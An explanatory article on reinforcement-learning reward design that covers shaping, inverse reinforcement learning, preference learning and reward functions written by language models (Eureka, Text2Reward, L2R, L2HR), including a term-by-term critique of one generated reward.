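# Reward functions written by large language models, and how well they capture what people want

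## What a reward function does and why people ask a language model to write it

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in some environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Engineers have usually written it by hand as a short piece of code. A small error in it can lead to seriously wrong behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have also asked large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write the function from a plain description of the behaviour they want.

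Suppose a robot has to push a package across a warehouse floor to a painted mark one metre away. The *state* is a set of numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the robot and the package. An *action* is a motor command, and the robot picks one every half second. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes this rule. A *trajectory* is the record of all the states and actions in one run. The reward function assigns a number to each step of the trajectory, and the sum of these numbers is the *return*. Most training algorithms also multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

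Many reward functions are weighted sums:

$$r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

Each *f* is a reward term, a quantity a program can measure, and each *w* is that term's weight. For the package, a designer might give 10 points per metre of progress towards the mark and subtract 0.05 for every step and 1 for every knock. Ignoring discounting, a hurried run that reaches the mark in 20 steps with three knocks then earns 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. A careful run that reaches it in 60 steps with no knocks earns 10 − 3 = 7, so training favours the careful run. If the designer halves the penalty for a knock, the hurried run earns 7.5 and training favours it instead.

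### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

The simplest reward for this task is 1 when the package is on the mark and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward is easy to write correctly but often hard to learn from, because an untrained robot moves more or less at random, rarely gets the package to the mark, and so almost always receives 0. A dense reward also gives credit for progress along the way.

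Dense rewards have their own problems. Suppose the designer gives a point whenever the package moves towards the mark and subtracts nothing when it slides back. The policy that earns the most reward is then to rock the package back and forth until the run ends. Knox makes the same point in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* with an agent on a grid of cells, where rewarding each step towards the goal can misalign the reward with the task.

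There is a safe way to add such payments, which researchers call potential-based shaping. The designer first gives every state *s* a score Φ(*s*), its potential; minus the distance to the mark would do. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of *n* steps, nearly all the terms in the discounted sum of these shaping rewards cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s₀*). The starting potential is the same whatever the robot does. The final term approaches zero in a long discounted run, and in a short one the designer can set the final potential to zero. The shaping rewards therefore shift every policy's return by the same amount and don't change the ranking of policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) recounts a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping of this form always preserves the set of optimal policies.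 The progress term in the package example has this form if γ is 1. The robot gains a point for moving ten centimetres forward, loses one for moving ten centimetres back, and gains nothing by rocking back and forth.

The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so the agent may not find that policy any faster. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping gave only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot. The potential-based terms were much less sensitive to changes of scale, however, which helps a designer who has to guess the weights.

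### The training reward and the task score

An agent learns from the training reward, while people judge the result by the task score, which might measure whether the package ended up on the mark. Multiplying every training reward by 100 raises the agent's total a hundredfold but doesn't bring the package any closer to the mark. People therefore can't compare two reward functions by the totals that agents earn under each one.

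Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this separation into a definition. Fix an agent (including its learning algorithm), a collection of environments and a score *F*, which they call fitness. The best reward function is the one whose agent gets the highest expected score:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big]$$

Here *h_r* is the history that an agent produces when it learns from reward *r*. The agent searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward, and this search sits inside the designer's search for a reward that leads the agent to a good result. Singh and colleagues score the agent's whole lifetime, including the mistakes it makes while learning. In *Eureka* (2023), the paper behind the best-known system in which a language model writes rewards, Ma, Liang and colleagues adapted the definition to score the policy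 that training produces. They call the general task the reward design problem, a name they credit to Singh and colleagues. They use the term reward generation for their own version, in which the reward has to be code written from a description of the task.

The best reward function, *r\**, by definition does at least as well as the obvious choice, which is to use the score itself as the reward. Singh and colleagues showed that it can do better. Their agent lived on a grid of 36 cells with two boxes. A closed box held food, but the agent had to open the box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. The score was the amount eaten. They tried 54,000 reward functions, each a table of values for combinations of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes (open, half-open or closed). The best one rewarded eating, but it also gave a higher reward for being hungry with a box half-open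 than for most other hungry states. In one version of the experiment, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Agents with the best reward function spent that time opening boxes and were ready when the food came.

Agents trained with some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less, because they did not stop to eat. They earned high training reward but scored poorly. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent earns high reward in a way that misses what the designer wanted.

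### Why writing rewards by hand goes wrong

In practice, designers mostly guess at a reward function, train with it, look at the result and revise. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Ma and colleagues, citing the same work, add that 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. The survey was small and predates the use of language models to write reward functions.

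Booth and colleagues also gave 30 participants an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, thirst returns at random, and the score counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function for this world is only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, but 53% of the participants submitted one whose best policy was not what they intended in at least one layout of the grid. The submissions produced the intended policy 83% of the time when food and water were in adjacent corners and 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners.

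The most common mistake, made by 83% of participants, was to set the numbers by how good each situation was, with the highest value for the best one. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The ranking looks sensible, but it teaches the agent to stand at the water and drink forever, because 0.3 on every step adds up and walking to the food risks thirst on the way. The algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, and only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this. Nearly all participants (97%) also added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward.

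Booth and colleagues also found that how well a reward function works depends on the training set-up. They ranked 5,196 reward functions for the same grid by how well agents scored when they learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward function led to an average cumulative score of 232,055 with one standard learning algorithm and 107 with another. A reward function that a designer has tuned until the agent behaves may therefore fail in a different set-up.

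The participants were mostly PhD students and advanced undergraduates, and the experiments used one toy world. But that world had only four numbers to set and an agreed score. A reward for a robot hand has more terms, awkward units, and often no score that everyone accepts, so there is little reason to expect people to do better at writing one manually.

### Getting a reward from behaviour and choices

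Well before language models, researchers looked for ways to avoid having people write reward functions by hand. One way is to infer the reward from demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of finding a reward function under which an expert's observed behaviour is optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took driving as their example. A driver balances several aims and can easily demonstrate how, but would struggle to write down how much each one counts. They assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known terms, so only the weights have to be learned. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that applied inverse reinforcement learning at scale. It estimated travellers' route preferences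 from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

The other approach asks people to compare. A person watches two trajectories, *A* and *B*, and says which is better; the answer is a preference label. To get from labels to a reward, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which ties the chance of each answer to the two returns *G*:

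$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}}$$

The predicted probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the returns. The careful run with the package earned 7 and the hurried one 6, so the formula predicts that someone with those weights picks the careful run 73% of the time. Fitting a reward means finding the weights that make the collected answers most likely.

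Both approaches run into the same obstacle, which is that many reward functions fit the same evidence. Double all the weights in the package example. The careful run now earns 14 and the hurried run 12, the order is the same, and so is the order of every other pair of runs. The best policy does not change either. No amount of watching a perfect expert, or of asking which run is better, can separate the original weights from the doubled ones. (The Bradley-Terry prediction does move, from 73% to 88%. In principle, then, repeated and slightly inconsistent answers carry information about scale. But a person who answers 88% of the time one way may care more about the difference or may just be paying closer attention, and the formula has no separate place for attention.)

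Doubling the reward is harmless if its only use is to train a policy, but other gaps in the evidence can change what the robot does. Suppose the weights on time and progress are known, the penalty for a knock is *w*, and the person prefers the careful run to the hurried one. This shows only that 7 is more than 9 − 3*w*, so *w* is above two-thirds. Values of 0.7 and 5 both fit that answer, but they lead to different choices when a shortcut saves 40 steps, worth 2 points, and causes one knock. The robot takes the shortcut if *w* is 0.7 and avoids it if *w* is 5. Asking the person to compare the careful run with a run of 40 steps and one knock would show whether *w* is above or below 1. Each answer narrows the range, but the questions must be well chosen to rule out values that would lead the robot to a different choice.

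Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the evidence the feasible set. They note that most methods pick one member arbitrarily and treat it as the true reward. They propose instead choosing the option with the best worst-case result across the set, and calculating how bad that worst case is. If it is very bad, the remedy is more evidence. A written description is another kind of evidence, and it can cover situations that no demonstration included, such as what to do about a bump in a warehouse where the expert never had one.

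### Outcome, manner and personal trade-offs

A person's instruction to "push the package to the mark, gently" has three levels of intention, and a reward function can capture one and miss the others.

The *outcome* is that the package ends up on the mark, which a program can check from the last state of a run. The *manner* is that the robot does it gently. To check that, someone has to look at the whole trajectory and have some idea of what "gently" means for a package. *Personal trade-offs* are how much of one aim a particular person will give up for another, in this case time against knocks. Two warehouse managers, one with a lorry waiting and one without, can type the same sentence, so a reader can't tell from it which trade-off the writer wants. The manager with the lorry waiting might set the penalty for a knock at 0.5 and the other might set it at 1, and with the other weights unchanged,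 they would want different runs.

The middle level, which covers how the person wants the task done, belongs in the reward, although the standard textbook seems to rule it out. Sutton and Barto, whom Booth and colleagues quote, write that the reward should tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". This is good advice about hints. If the designer rewards the robot for getting behind the package first, and there is a better way to reach the mark, that reward steers the robot away from it. But gentleness is part of what the person asked for, and a manager who finds the package crushed on the mark will not feel that the robot did as it was told. The mathematics of shaping provides a useful way to distinguish hints from wishes about manner. A hint should leave the best policy unchanged, so it can go into a potential, whereas a wish about manner has no effect unless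 it can change the best policy.

### From templates to written code

People were automating reward design before language models existed. In one early attempt, Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions in a table whose rows they had picked by hand. In the same year, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used genetic programming, which evolves small programs, to find rewards that made a task easier for an agent to learn. Such searches need a score to guide them and can't use a written description of what someone wants.

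With a language model, a person can specify a reward by describing the desired behaviour in words. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large language model, such a description and a text account of what an agent had done, and used the model's judgement of whether the two matched as the reward. The person doesn't have to write any reward code, but this method requires querying the model repeatedly during training and leaves no formula that anyone can read and correct.

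The alternative is to have the model write the formula once, as a program that then computes the rewards. The program takes almost no compute to run, and an engineer can read it term by term. L2R, a system that Yu and colleagues built in 2023, did this with a template. As Ma and colleagues describe it, one language model fills in the template to describe how the robot should move, and another turns the result into calls to reward terms that people wrote beforehand. The model sets the parameters but cannot use a term that nobody supplied. Eureka has no template. Its model gets the source code of the simulated environment and a description of the task, and writes the reward function freely.

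The language model often writes a reward function much like the weighted sum for the package. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version adds a rotation term and a distance term with equal weight. After revision, the total is 0.5 times the rotation term, plus 0.3 times the distance term, minus 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. The terms are easy to connect to the task, but the language model guessed the weights, as an engineer would have.

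## Writing the first reward function from a description

To write a usable reward, a language model needs more than a sentence like "turn the object to the target." It also needs the names of the quantities that the simulator records, such as the position of each fingertip, and the kind of answer that the training program accepts. Researchers put all of this into the prompt. They differ more in the output they ask for, which may be a verdict on each run, a completed form, free-form code, or separate rewards for choosing subtasks and for carrying them out. That choice limits what the reward can express and determines how much computing the method takes and how much of the result a person can check.

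### What goes into the prompt

The task description is often one line. For Eureka, Ma and colleagues used the official description from each benchmark where they could. The one for a robot hand reads "To make the shadow hand spin the object to a target orientation". Such descriptions can be wrong. In the description of a task called DoorOpenInward, the robot hands are supposed to close an open door, but the task score gives credit when a door-handle distance is above 0.5, which presumably means that the doors are open. A reward function that followed the description literally would train the opposite of what the score measures.

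The model also needs information about the environment. Ma and colleagues run a script that copies the parts of the simulator's source code where the state and action variables appear, leaving out the simulator's internal workings and any existing reward. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead have experts write a compact summary in the style of Python code, with a class for each robot and object. They add a list of helper functions and one worked example, which a search program picks from a library by finding the instruction most similar to the new one. The program skips the expert's reward for the task itself so that the model can't copy it. Experts have to write a new summary for each environment, while the script needs only access to the source code.

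Formatting instructions in the prompt influence the reward that the model writes. Eureka prompts the model to return each reward term separately along with the total, and to use only variables that exist in the environment. It also suggests squeezing terms into a fixed range with an exponential function and giving each one its own "temperature", a number that sets how sharply the term responds. Rewards written under these instructions tend to contain many exponentials, which are easy to get the wrong way round.

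### A verdict instead of a formula

The most direct way to use a language model is to have it judge the agent's behaviour. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds each prompt from an explanation of the task, the user's aim, a text account of what the agent just did, and a question about whether it meets the aim. A short program turns the model's answer into 1 or 0, and the agent trains on that number. For the warehouse robot, the account might be "reached the mark in 20 steps with three knocks", and the model would decide whether that was gentle.

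Writing a reward function from a description can work for aims that are hard to write as a formula. In one experiment, agents learned to bargain over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as stubborn or versatile. GPT-3 judged whether they showed that style, using a prompt with only three example negotiations, each labeled yes or no with a short explanation. On average, its verdicts agreed with a precise definition of the style 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a conventional classifier trained on the same three examples. The classifier needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3. Agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts scored 80% against the definition, and agents trained on the definition itself scored 84%.

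In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. People differ in how unfair an offer they will accept, and Kwon and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to learn one user's limit. GPT-3 judged offers accurately after a single example with an explanation, but without the explanation its accuracy fell by 32% on average.

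They also ran a pilot study in which ten people chose a negotiating style, in some cases one of their own such as "polite" or "ambitious", and explained three examples of it. These users gave the resulting agent 3.7 out of 5 for how well it matched their style, and gave 1.6 to an agent trained on the same examples with the answers reversed. An agent trained on reversed answers is easy to outscore, but the result does suggest that a few explained examples can help train an agent to follow a style as the user understands it.

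One problem is that a single yes or no for a whole run is a sparse reward. Another is the number of queries to the model, which *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) gives as a reason for having the model write a reward function instead. Kwon and colleagues avoided repeated queries in the simplest games by asking the model about the possible outcomes in advance and saving its answers. That is feasible for a game with four outcomes, but nobody can list everything a robot hand might do. A third problem is that a person can't tell from reading the prompt and individual verdicts how the model will judge the next run.

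### Filling in a template

Yu and colleagues' L2R gives up some of this freedom in exchange for speed and readability. Its reward always has the same form:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each *r* is the gap between some quantity and its target ψ, the function *n* turns the gap into a penalty that is never negative, and *w* is the weight. If a robot dog should stand upright with its body 0.65 metres off the ground, one of the gaps is the body's current height minus 0.65 metres. L2R uses two language models. One fills in a plain-English form, with blanks for things like the height of the body and how often each foot steps, and the other uses the answers to set the targets.

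L2R can capture the outcome someone wants and much of how they want it done, but its designers set the trade-offs. They chose the weights so that the reward terms would have roughly equal magnitude. According to the paper's appendix, the model can set a weight to zero to switch a term off, but none of the functions in the published prompts accepts any other weight. Someone who tells the robot dog that speed matters more than a level back can therefore get a higher target speed, but can't change how heavily the reward penalizes tilt relative to speed.

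Yu and colleagues tested whether the English form is needed or the model could go straight from the instruction to the code. When asked to turn on a tap, the full system wrote one reward for moving the palm to the handle and another for opening the tap. The version without the form rewarded only the opening, which is the correct outcome, but it gave no reward for moving the hand toward the tap.

The researchers tested L2R on 17 tasks, generating ten rewards for each task and running each reward 50 times. They report that the full system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a method in which the model strings together ready-made movements. L2R is also quick to use because it doesn't train a policy. Instead, a planner finds a short sequence of actions that scores well under the reward, carries out the start of it, and plans again, so the user sees the behaviour almost immediately.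 In one demonstration, a user got the robot dog to moonwalk with four instructions, including one that explained what a moonwalk is.

L2R's rewards are also the easiest to check. Anyone who knows what the functions do can see that the program rewards having the palm near the handle and the tap open. But if nobody wrote a term for contact force, the form can't express the warehouse manager's "gently", except perhaps as a lower target speed. It also can't describe a reward that changes over time, and each type of robot needs its own form.

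### Writing the code freely

In Text2Reward, the model can write any formula that the environment's variables allow. For stacking one cube on another, the formula can first reward reaching the cube and then, once the gripper holds it, moving it into place. The formula can also use an object's whole surface, which helped with an office chair because a single point describes its shape badly. When Xie and colleagues adapted L2R's prompt to their own training set-up, it was usable on only two tasks in one of their benchmarks, partly because it lacked this ability.

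About 10% of the reward functions GPT-4 drafted as free-form code contained errors. Xie and colleagues reduced this to nearly zero by running each draft and returning the error messages to the model. They then trained policies on 17 manipulation tasks. On 13 of them, the generated reward did about as well as the experts' reward or better, in both success rate and speed of learning. They had tuned the training settings for the experts' rewards, so the comparison, if anything, slightly favored the experts.

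They had no expert rewards for six other tasks, including a backflip for a one-legged robot and leg-waving for a four-legged one, so they watched 100 runs of each and agreed that between 94% and 100% had succeeded. Judges who hadn't built the system would be better, though a backflip is fairly easy to recognise.

A program that runs and trains well may still be based on a misreading of the instruction. When Xie and colleagues told the four-legged robot to "lie down", they didn't specify which way up it should be, and the user had to correct the result afterwards. Similarly, an instruction to open a cabinet doesn't specify where to pull the door. Pulling its edge works as well as pulling the handle but is more likely to damage the furniture, so the user would probably choose the handle if asked.

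Eureka's first step is much the same, but without the expert summary or the worked example. Ma and colleagues sample 16 drafts at a time, and in every environment they tried, at least one draft in the first batch ran. They also say that a first draft that runs can be far from the best, and the rest of Eureka searches for improvements.

When the language model writes unrestricted code, training takes most of the time, because the user has to wait for a policy to learn before seeing any behaviour. Anyone who reads the code also has to check arbitrary formulas instead of a few familiar functions.

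### Rewards for choosing a subtask and for carrying it out

Some instructions specify the order of work. A warehouse manager might want a robot to finish all the fragile packages before starting on the others, and to go around a wet patch only while carrying a fragile package. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state and action. If the state doesn't record which package the robot delivered last, the function can't express the rule about order.

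Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, deal with this by asking for two reward functions. Their method, L2HR, is for agents that make decisions at two levels, where a high-level policy picks the next subtask and a low-level policy carries it out. Each policy has its own reward:

$$r_H = r_{\text{task}}(s,o) + \tilde r_H(o^-,s,o) \qquad\qquad r_L = r_{\text{progress}}(s,o,a) + \tilde r_L(s,o,a)$$

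Here *o* is the current subtask and *o⁻* is the previous one. The first part of each reward already exists and rewards completing the task. The language model writes the parts marked with a tilde, which express the user's wishes. The high-level part can depend on the previous subtask, and the low-level part can depend on the current one.

Qian and colleagues prove that such a pair can express wishes that a flat reward, meaning a single function of state and action, cannot. This holds only because the state leaves out the previous and current subtasks. A designer who added them to the state could write the same wishes as a flat reward. L2HR already provides those variables and gives the model a separate prompt for each level.

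The prompt also includes the approximate size of the task reward, because the reward for a wish has no effect if it is too small and can stop the agent from doing the task if it is too large. The model therefore still has to guess how much a person would give up to, say, avoid the wet patch.

They tested L2HR in three simulated worlds. In a rescue scenario the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another, and to avoid danger zones while carrying them. In a household scene it had to alternate between apples and eggs and to keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. In a kitchen it had to chop vegetables in a set order. GPT-4o wrote eight candidate rewards in each of three trials, so there were 24 for each set-up. One baseline used the same model to write flat rewards, and another used the task reward alone. Qian and colleagues then measured how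 many of the resulting policies got the highest possible score on hand-written versions of the wishes:

| World and wish | Task reward only | Flat reward | L2HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: one supply type at a time | 20% | 12.5% | 77% |
| Rescue: avoid danger zones | 0% | 62.5% | 77% |
| Household: alternate items | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Household: avoid the stool | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 0% | 10% | 93% |

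The percentages for flat rewards and L2HR leave out every candidate whose policy failed to complete the task. In the rescue world, 69% of L2HR's remaining policies had a perfect total score. That figure only fits 9 out of 13, so about 9 of the original 24 candidates, or 38%, had a perfect score. Flat rewards failed more often at each stage, so L2HR would still do better if the failures were counted.

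The kitchen is the fairest test because a flat reward could in principle express the chopping order there. It would have to detect from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion, and only one flat candidate did so. In the other two worlds, the flat method lacked information it needed for the wish about order. L2HR also had an advantage because a person had already separated the wishes about what to do next from those about how to do it, while the flat prompt combined them in one description.

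In the household scene, the flat rewards also failed to capture an instruction to stay away from the stool on the way to pick up or deliver an egg. They applied the penalty only at the moment of picking up or putting down, when the walk was already over. Policies trained on them scored −35 on average for avoiding the stool, worse than the −23 of policies trained without the penalty. L2HR's policies scored −4.

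Qian and colleagues then showed videos of the policies to 30 people, 15 for each of two worlds, who rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the written wishes. L2HR averaged 4.76 for keeping to one supply type and 4.47 for the chopping order, compared with 2.42 and 1.70 for flat rewards. The two methods were rated similarly for avoiding danger zones, which makes sense because the state already shows whether the agent is carrying something. The raters compared the behaviour with someone else's instructions, so the study measures how well the reward captured a text, not whether the agent would have satisfied a user with wishes of their own.

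L2HR takes more compute than one flat reward because each candidate that passes the checks at either level needs its own training run. But a person can read its reward as two short programs, each about one kind of decision.

All four methods used language models from 2022 to 2024. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, so the failure rates above are likely out of date. However, better coding doesn't resolve ambiguity in an instruction such as "lie down", which doesn't specify which way up the robot should be.

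### Reading one reward term by term

Ma and colleagues print both versions of their reward for turning an object in a robot hand in a single listing. Going by the order of the lines and the labels on the edits, the first draft was

$$r = e^{-20\,E} + d$$

and the revised version was

$$r = 0.5\,e^{-30\,E} + 0.3\,e^{-10\,d} - 0.2\,P$$

*E* is the rotation error, *d* is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and *P* is what the code calls the angular velocity penalty. The names and comments all make sense. The numbers below come from putting values into these formulas, not from Ma and colleagues' reported results.

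The rotation term is 1 when the object is in the target orientation and falls as the error grows. At an error of 0.1, about 74 degrees from the target, it is 0.14 with the original temperature of 20 and 0.05 with the new temperature of 30. The revision therefore sharpens the peak but leaves less reward to guide the hand when the object is far from the target orientation. At 180 degrees from the target, the term is below 0.0001 with either temperature, so a reward that looks dense is nearly sparse for much of the early training.

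There is also a problem with how the code measures the error. It stores an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers *q*, and compares it with the target *g*:

$$E = \frac{|\,q\cdot g - 1\,|}{2}$$

If the two sets of numbers are identical, their product *q·g* is 1 and the error is 0. But flipping the sign of all four numbers in a quaternion gives the same orientation. The product is then −1 and the error is 1, the largest value possible, so an object in exactly the right orientation receives almost no reward. How often this happens depends on how the simulator stores orientations. Taking the absolute value of *q·g* before subtracting would fix the problem. Ma and colleagues' handwritten rotation term for their L2R baseline on the same task ignores the sign.

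The distance term in the first draft has the wrong sign. The code adds it to the total as a reward, so the hand earns more when its fingers are further from the object. Suppose the hand holds the object 74 degrees off target with a fingertip 3 centimetres away. It earns 0.14 for orientation and 0.03 for distance, or 0.17 per step. If it drops the object and the nearest finger is 20 centimetres away, it can earn 0.20, unless the simulator ends the run at that point. A hand that has already learned to turn the object correctly earns about 1.03, so the best policy may not change, but early in training the hand can earn more by dropping the object than by holding it. The revised version fixes this by giving a distance reward of 0.74 at 3 centimetres and 0.14 at 20, before weighting.

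The penalty for spinning too fast is zero up to a speed of 0.5, and above that it is

$$P = e^{-5\,(\text{speed} - 0.5)}$$

| Speed | Penalty *P* | Amount subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The penalty is largest just above the limit and almost disappears at high speed. A hand that spins the object slightly too fast can avoid the penalty by slowing down or by spinning much faster. Using 1 − *P* above the limit would give a penalty that grows with speed, from 0.39 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.99 at 1.5.

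The error probably comes from the prompt's advice to transform terms with an exponential. An expression like e^(−x) turns a small distance into a large reward, which is right for the first two terms in the revised version. But when the same expression is applied to excess speed and then subtracted, the penalty shrinks as the excess speed grows, which is the opposite of what a penalty should do. The task score for this hand counts how many target orientations it reaches in a row. A hand that spins faster may reach more of them, so a high score would not show that the penalty works.

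Checking that a term looks like others of its kind is not enough either. In *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Mo (2026) gives each term in a first draft an uncertainty score, which is low when the term's code closely resembles other reward code in wording or meaning. The model then rewrites the terms with high scores. This check would probably miss the reversed penalty, which has a standard name and nearly the same form as the distance term.

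## Revising a reward by training agents and comparing them

A careful reader can find a badly shaped penalty in the code, but someone has to train a policy to find out what a robot will learn from the whole function. Engineers usually do this one reward at a time. Eureka trains policies on 16 rewards at once, compares the policies, and has the language model revise the best reward.

### Eureka's search, step by step

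One round of the search that Ma and colleagues designed goes like this:

1. The program samples 16 candidate rewards from the language model, all from the same prompt.
2. It trains one policy with each candidate that runs.
3. It measures each policy by the task score, which comes with the benchmark.
4. It picks the candidate with the highest score and writes a *reward reflection*, a text summary of how each reward term and the task score moved during training.
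5. It puts the winning code and the summary into the prompt and asks for 16 revisions.

After five rounds, the program returns the best reward it has found. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times for each environment and reported the best result, so they chose each reward from up to 400 candidates (16 per round × 5 rounds × 5 runs).

Sampling 16 reward functions at a time protects the search against code that doesn't run. Suppose 70% of the samples for some environment fail to run. The samples are independent, so the chance that all 16 fail is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. With four samples it would be 24%.

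Each candidate gets only one training run during the search, and two runs with the same reward can end quite differently, so a candidate may win a round partly by luck. Ma and colleagues retrained every final reward five times and averaged the results, which removes most of that luck from the published scores but doesn't correct a wrong choice made during the search.

The search can also lose a good reward, because the program keeps the prompt short by including only the previous round's winner and its summary. If all 16 revisions are worse than the reward they came from, the best of them still becomes the starting point for the next round, and the program leaves the better reward out of all later prompts.

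One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Ma and colleagues estimate that four of the older V100s would be enough.

### What the model sees between rounds

The task score shows that a reward worked badly, but not why. The reward reflection therefore lists the value of every term at about ten points in training, along with the task score and the length of the runs. According to the prompt, the model should rewrite the whole function if the success rate stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that barely changes, and shrink any term that is much larger than the rest.

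In one example, a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible. The reward had a speed term (the exponential of forward speed) and a posture term (the exponential of torso height). During training, the speed term rose from 1 to about 200 while the posture term stayed near 3.3. The language model then divided the speed by 5 before taking the exponential, which reduced the speed term from 204 to about 2.9 at the same speed. It also added a penalty for energetic movements, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

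But the advice can mislead the model. According to the prompt, if a term barely changes, training can't improve it. The humanoid's posture term was flat from the start, but its value corresponded to a torso height of about 1.2 metres, so the robot was probably already upright.

In another example, a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation. The first reward had only a rotation term and scored 9.29. The model rated that term adequate and added a penalty for spinning the object faster than a limit of 5. The new penalty has the same reversed shape as the one in Ma and colleagues' printed listing, but training and comparing policies did not expose the fault, because the score still rose to 10.43. With one training run for each version, the rise could be noise, but the search counts it as an improvement either way.

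### The 2023 results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the IsaacGym simulator and ranged from balancing a pole to running on two legs. The other 20 required a pair of robot hands to do things like throw and catch an object or open a bottle. They compared Eureka's rewards with those the benchmarks' designers wrote, with rewards from L2R, and with training on the task score itself.

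According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, which is 24 of 29. In the body of the paper, Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human rewards on all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. These also add up to 24, so the 83% includes ties, and Eureka did worse than the human reward on the other five tasks.

The other headline figure is an average improvement of 52%. It uses a score that compares each method with two reference points:

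$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

Here "sparse" is the result of training on the task score directly. A method scores 0 if it does no better than that and 1 if it matches the human reward. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 because a few were very large. One Eureka reward for opening a cabinet, for example, scored 11.98. The limit is reasonable, but the 52% depends on where they set it.

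Some of Eureka's advantage over L2R comes from writing free-form code. Eureka's first round, before any revision, did better than L2R, even though L2R also had 16 samples in each of five runs and its terms were modelled on the human rewards.

Ma and colleagues also tested which parts of the search matter. When they gave the model only the task score instead of the full reward reflection, the average normalised score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops for robots with more moving parts. When they generated 32 first drafts in a single round, the best draft did worse than the best from two rounds of 16. They call the evolutionary search indispensable, but this comparison used only 32 candidates, so it doesn't show how well 80 or 400 first drafts would do. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, Eureka did worse but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most IsaacGym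 tasks.

### Up to 400 candidates against one

The comparison uses a single human-written reward function for each task. Its designers presumably revised it too, but nobody recorded how often, and they are unlikely to have trained 400 policies. An engineer who trained that many would probably also have found a better reward function.

Other details of the comparison favoured the human rewards. The benchmarks' designers had tuned the training settings to work well with their own rewards, and Ma and colleagues used those settings unchanged. Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of reward functions can change almost completely with the discount factor, so these settings may have worsened Eureka's results considerably. Nobody has measured how far the two effects cancel out.

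In every one of these tasks, the search also had the task score as a target. The results show that a language model with a training loop is good at raising a measure that somebody has already chosen, but not that it can find out what people want. The humanoid's score, for example, is its forward speed, but when Ma and colleagues showed people two running styles, most preferred the slower one, which a person's comments had helped to shape.

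Ma and colleagues also argue that Eureka finds new kinds of reward. They compared the values that Eureka's reward and the human reward gave to each step that agents went through in training. The correlation was mostly weak, and in a few cases negative even though Eureka's policy scored higher. They take this as evidence that Eureka can discover design principles that go against human intuition.

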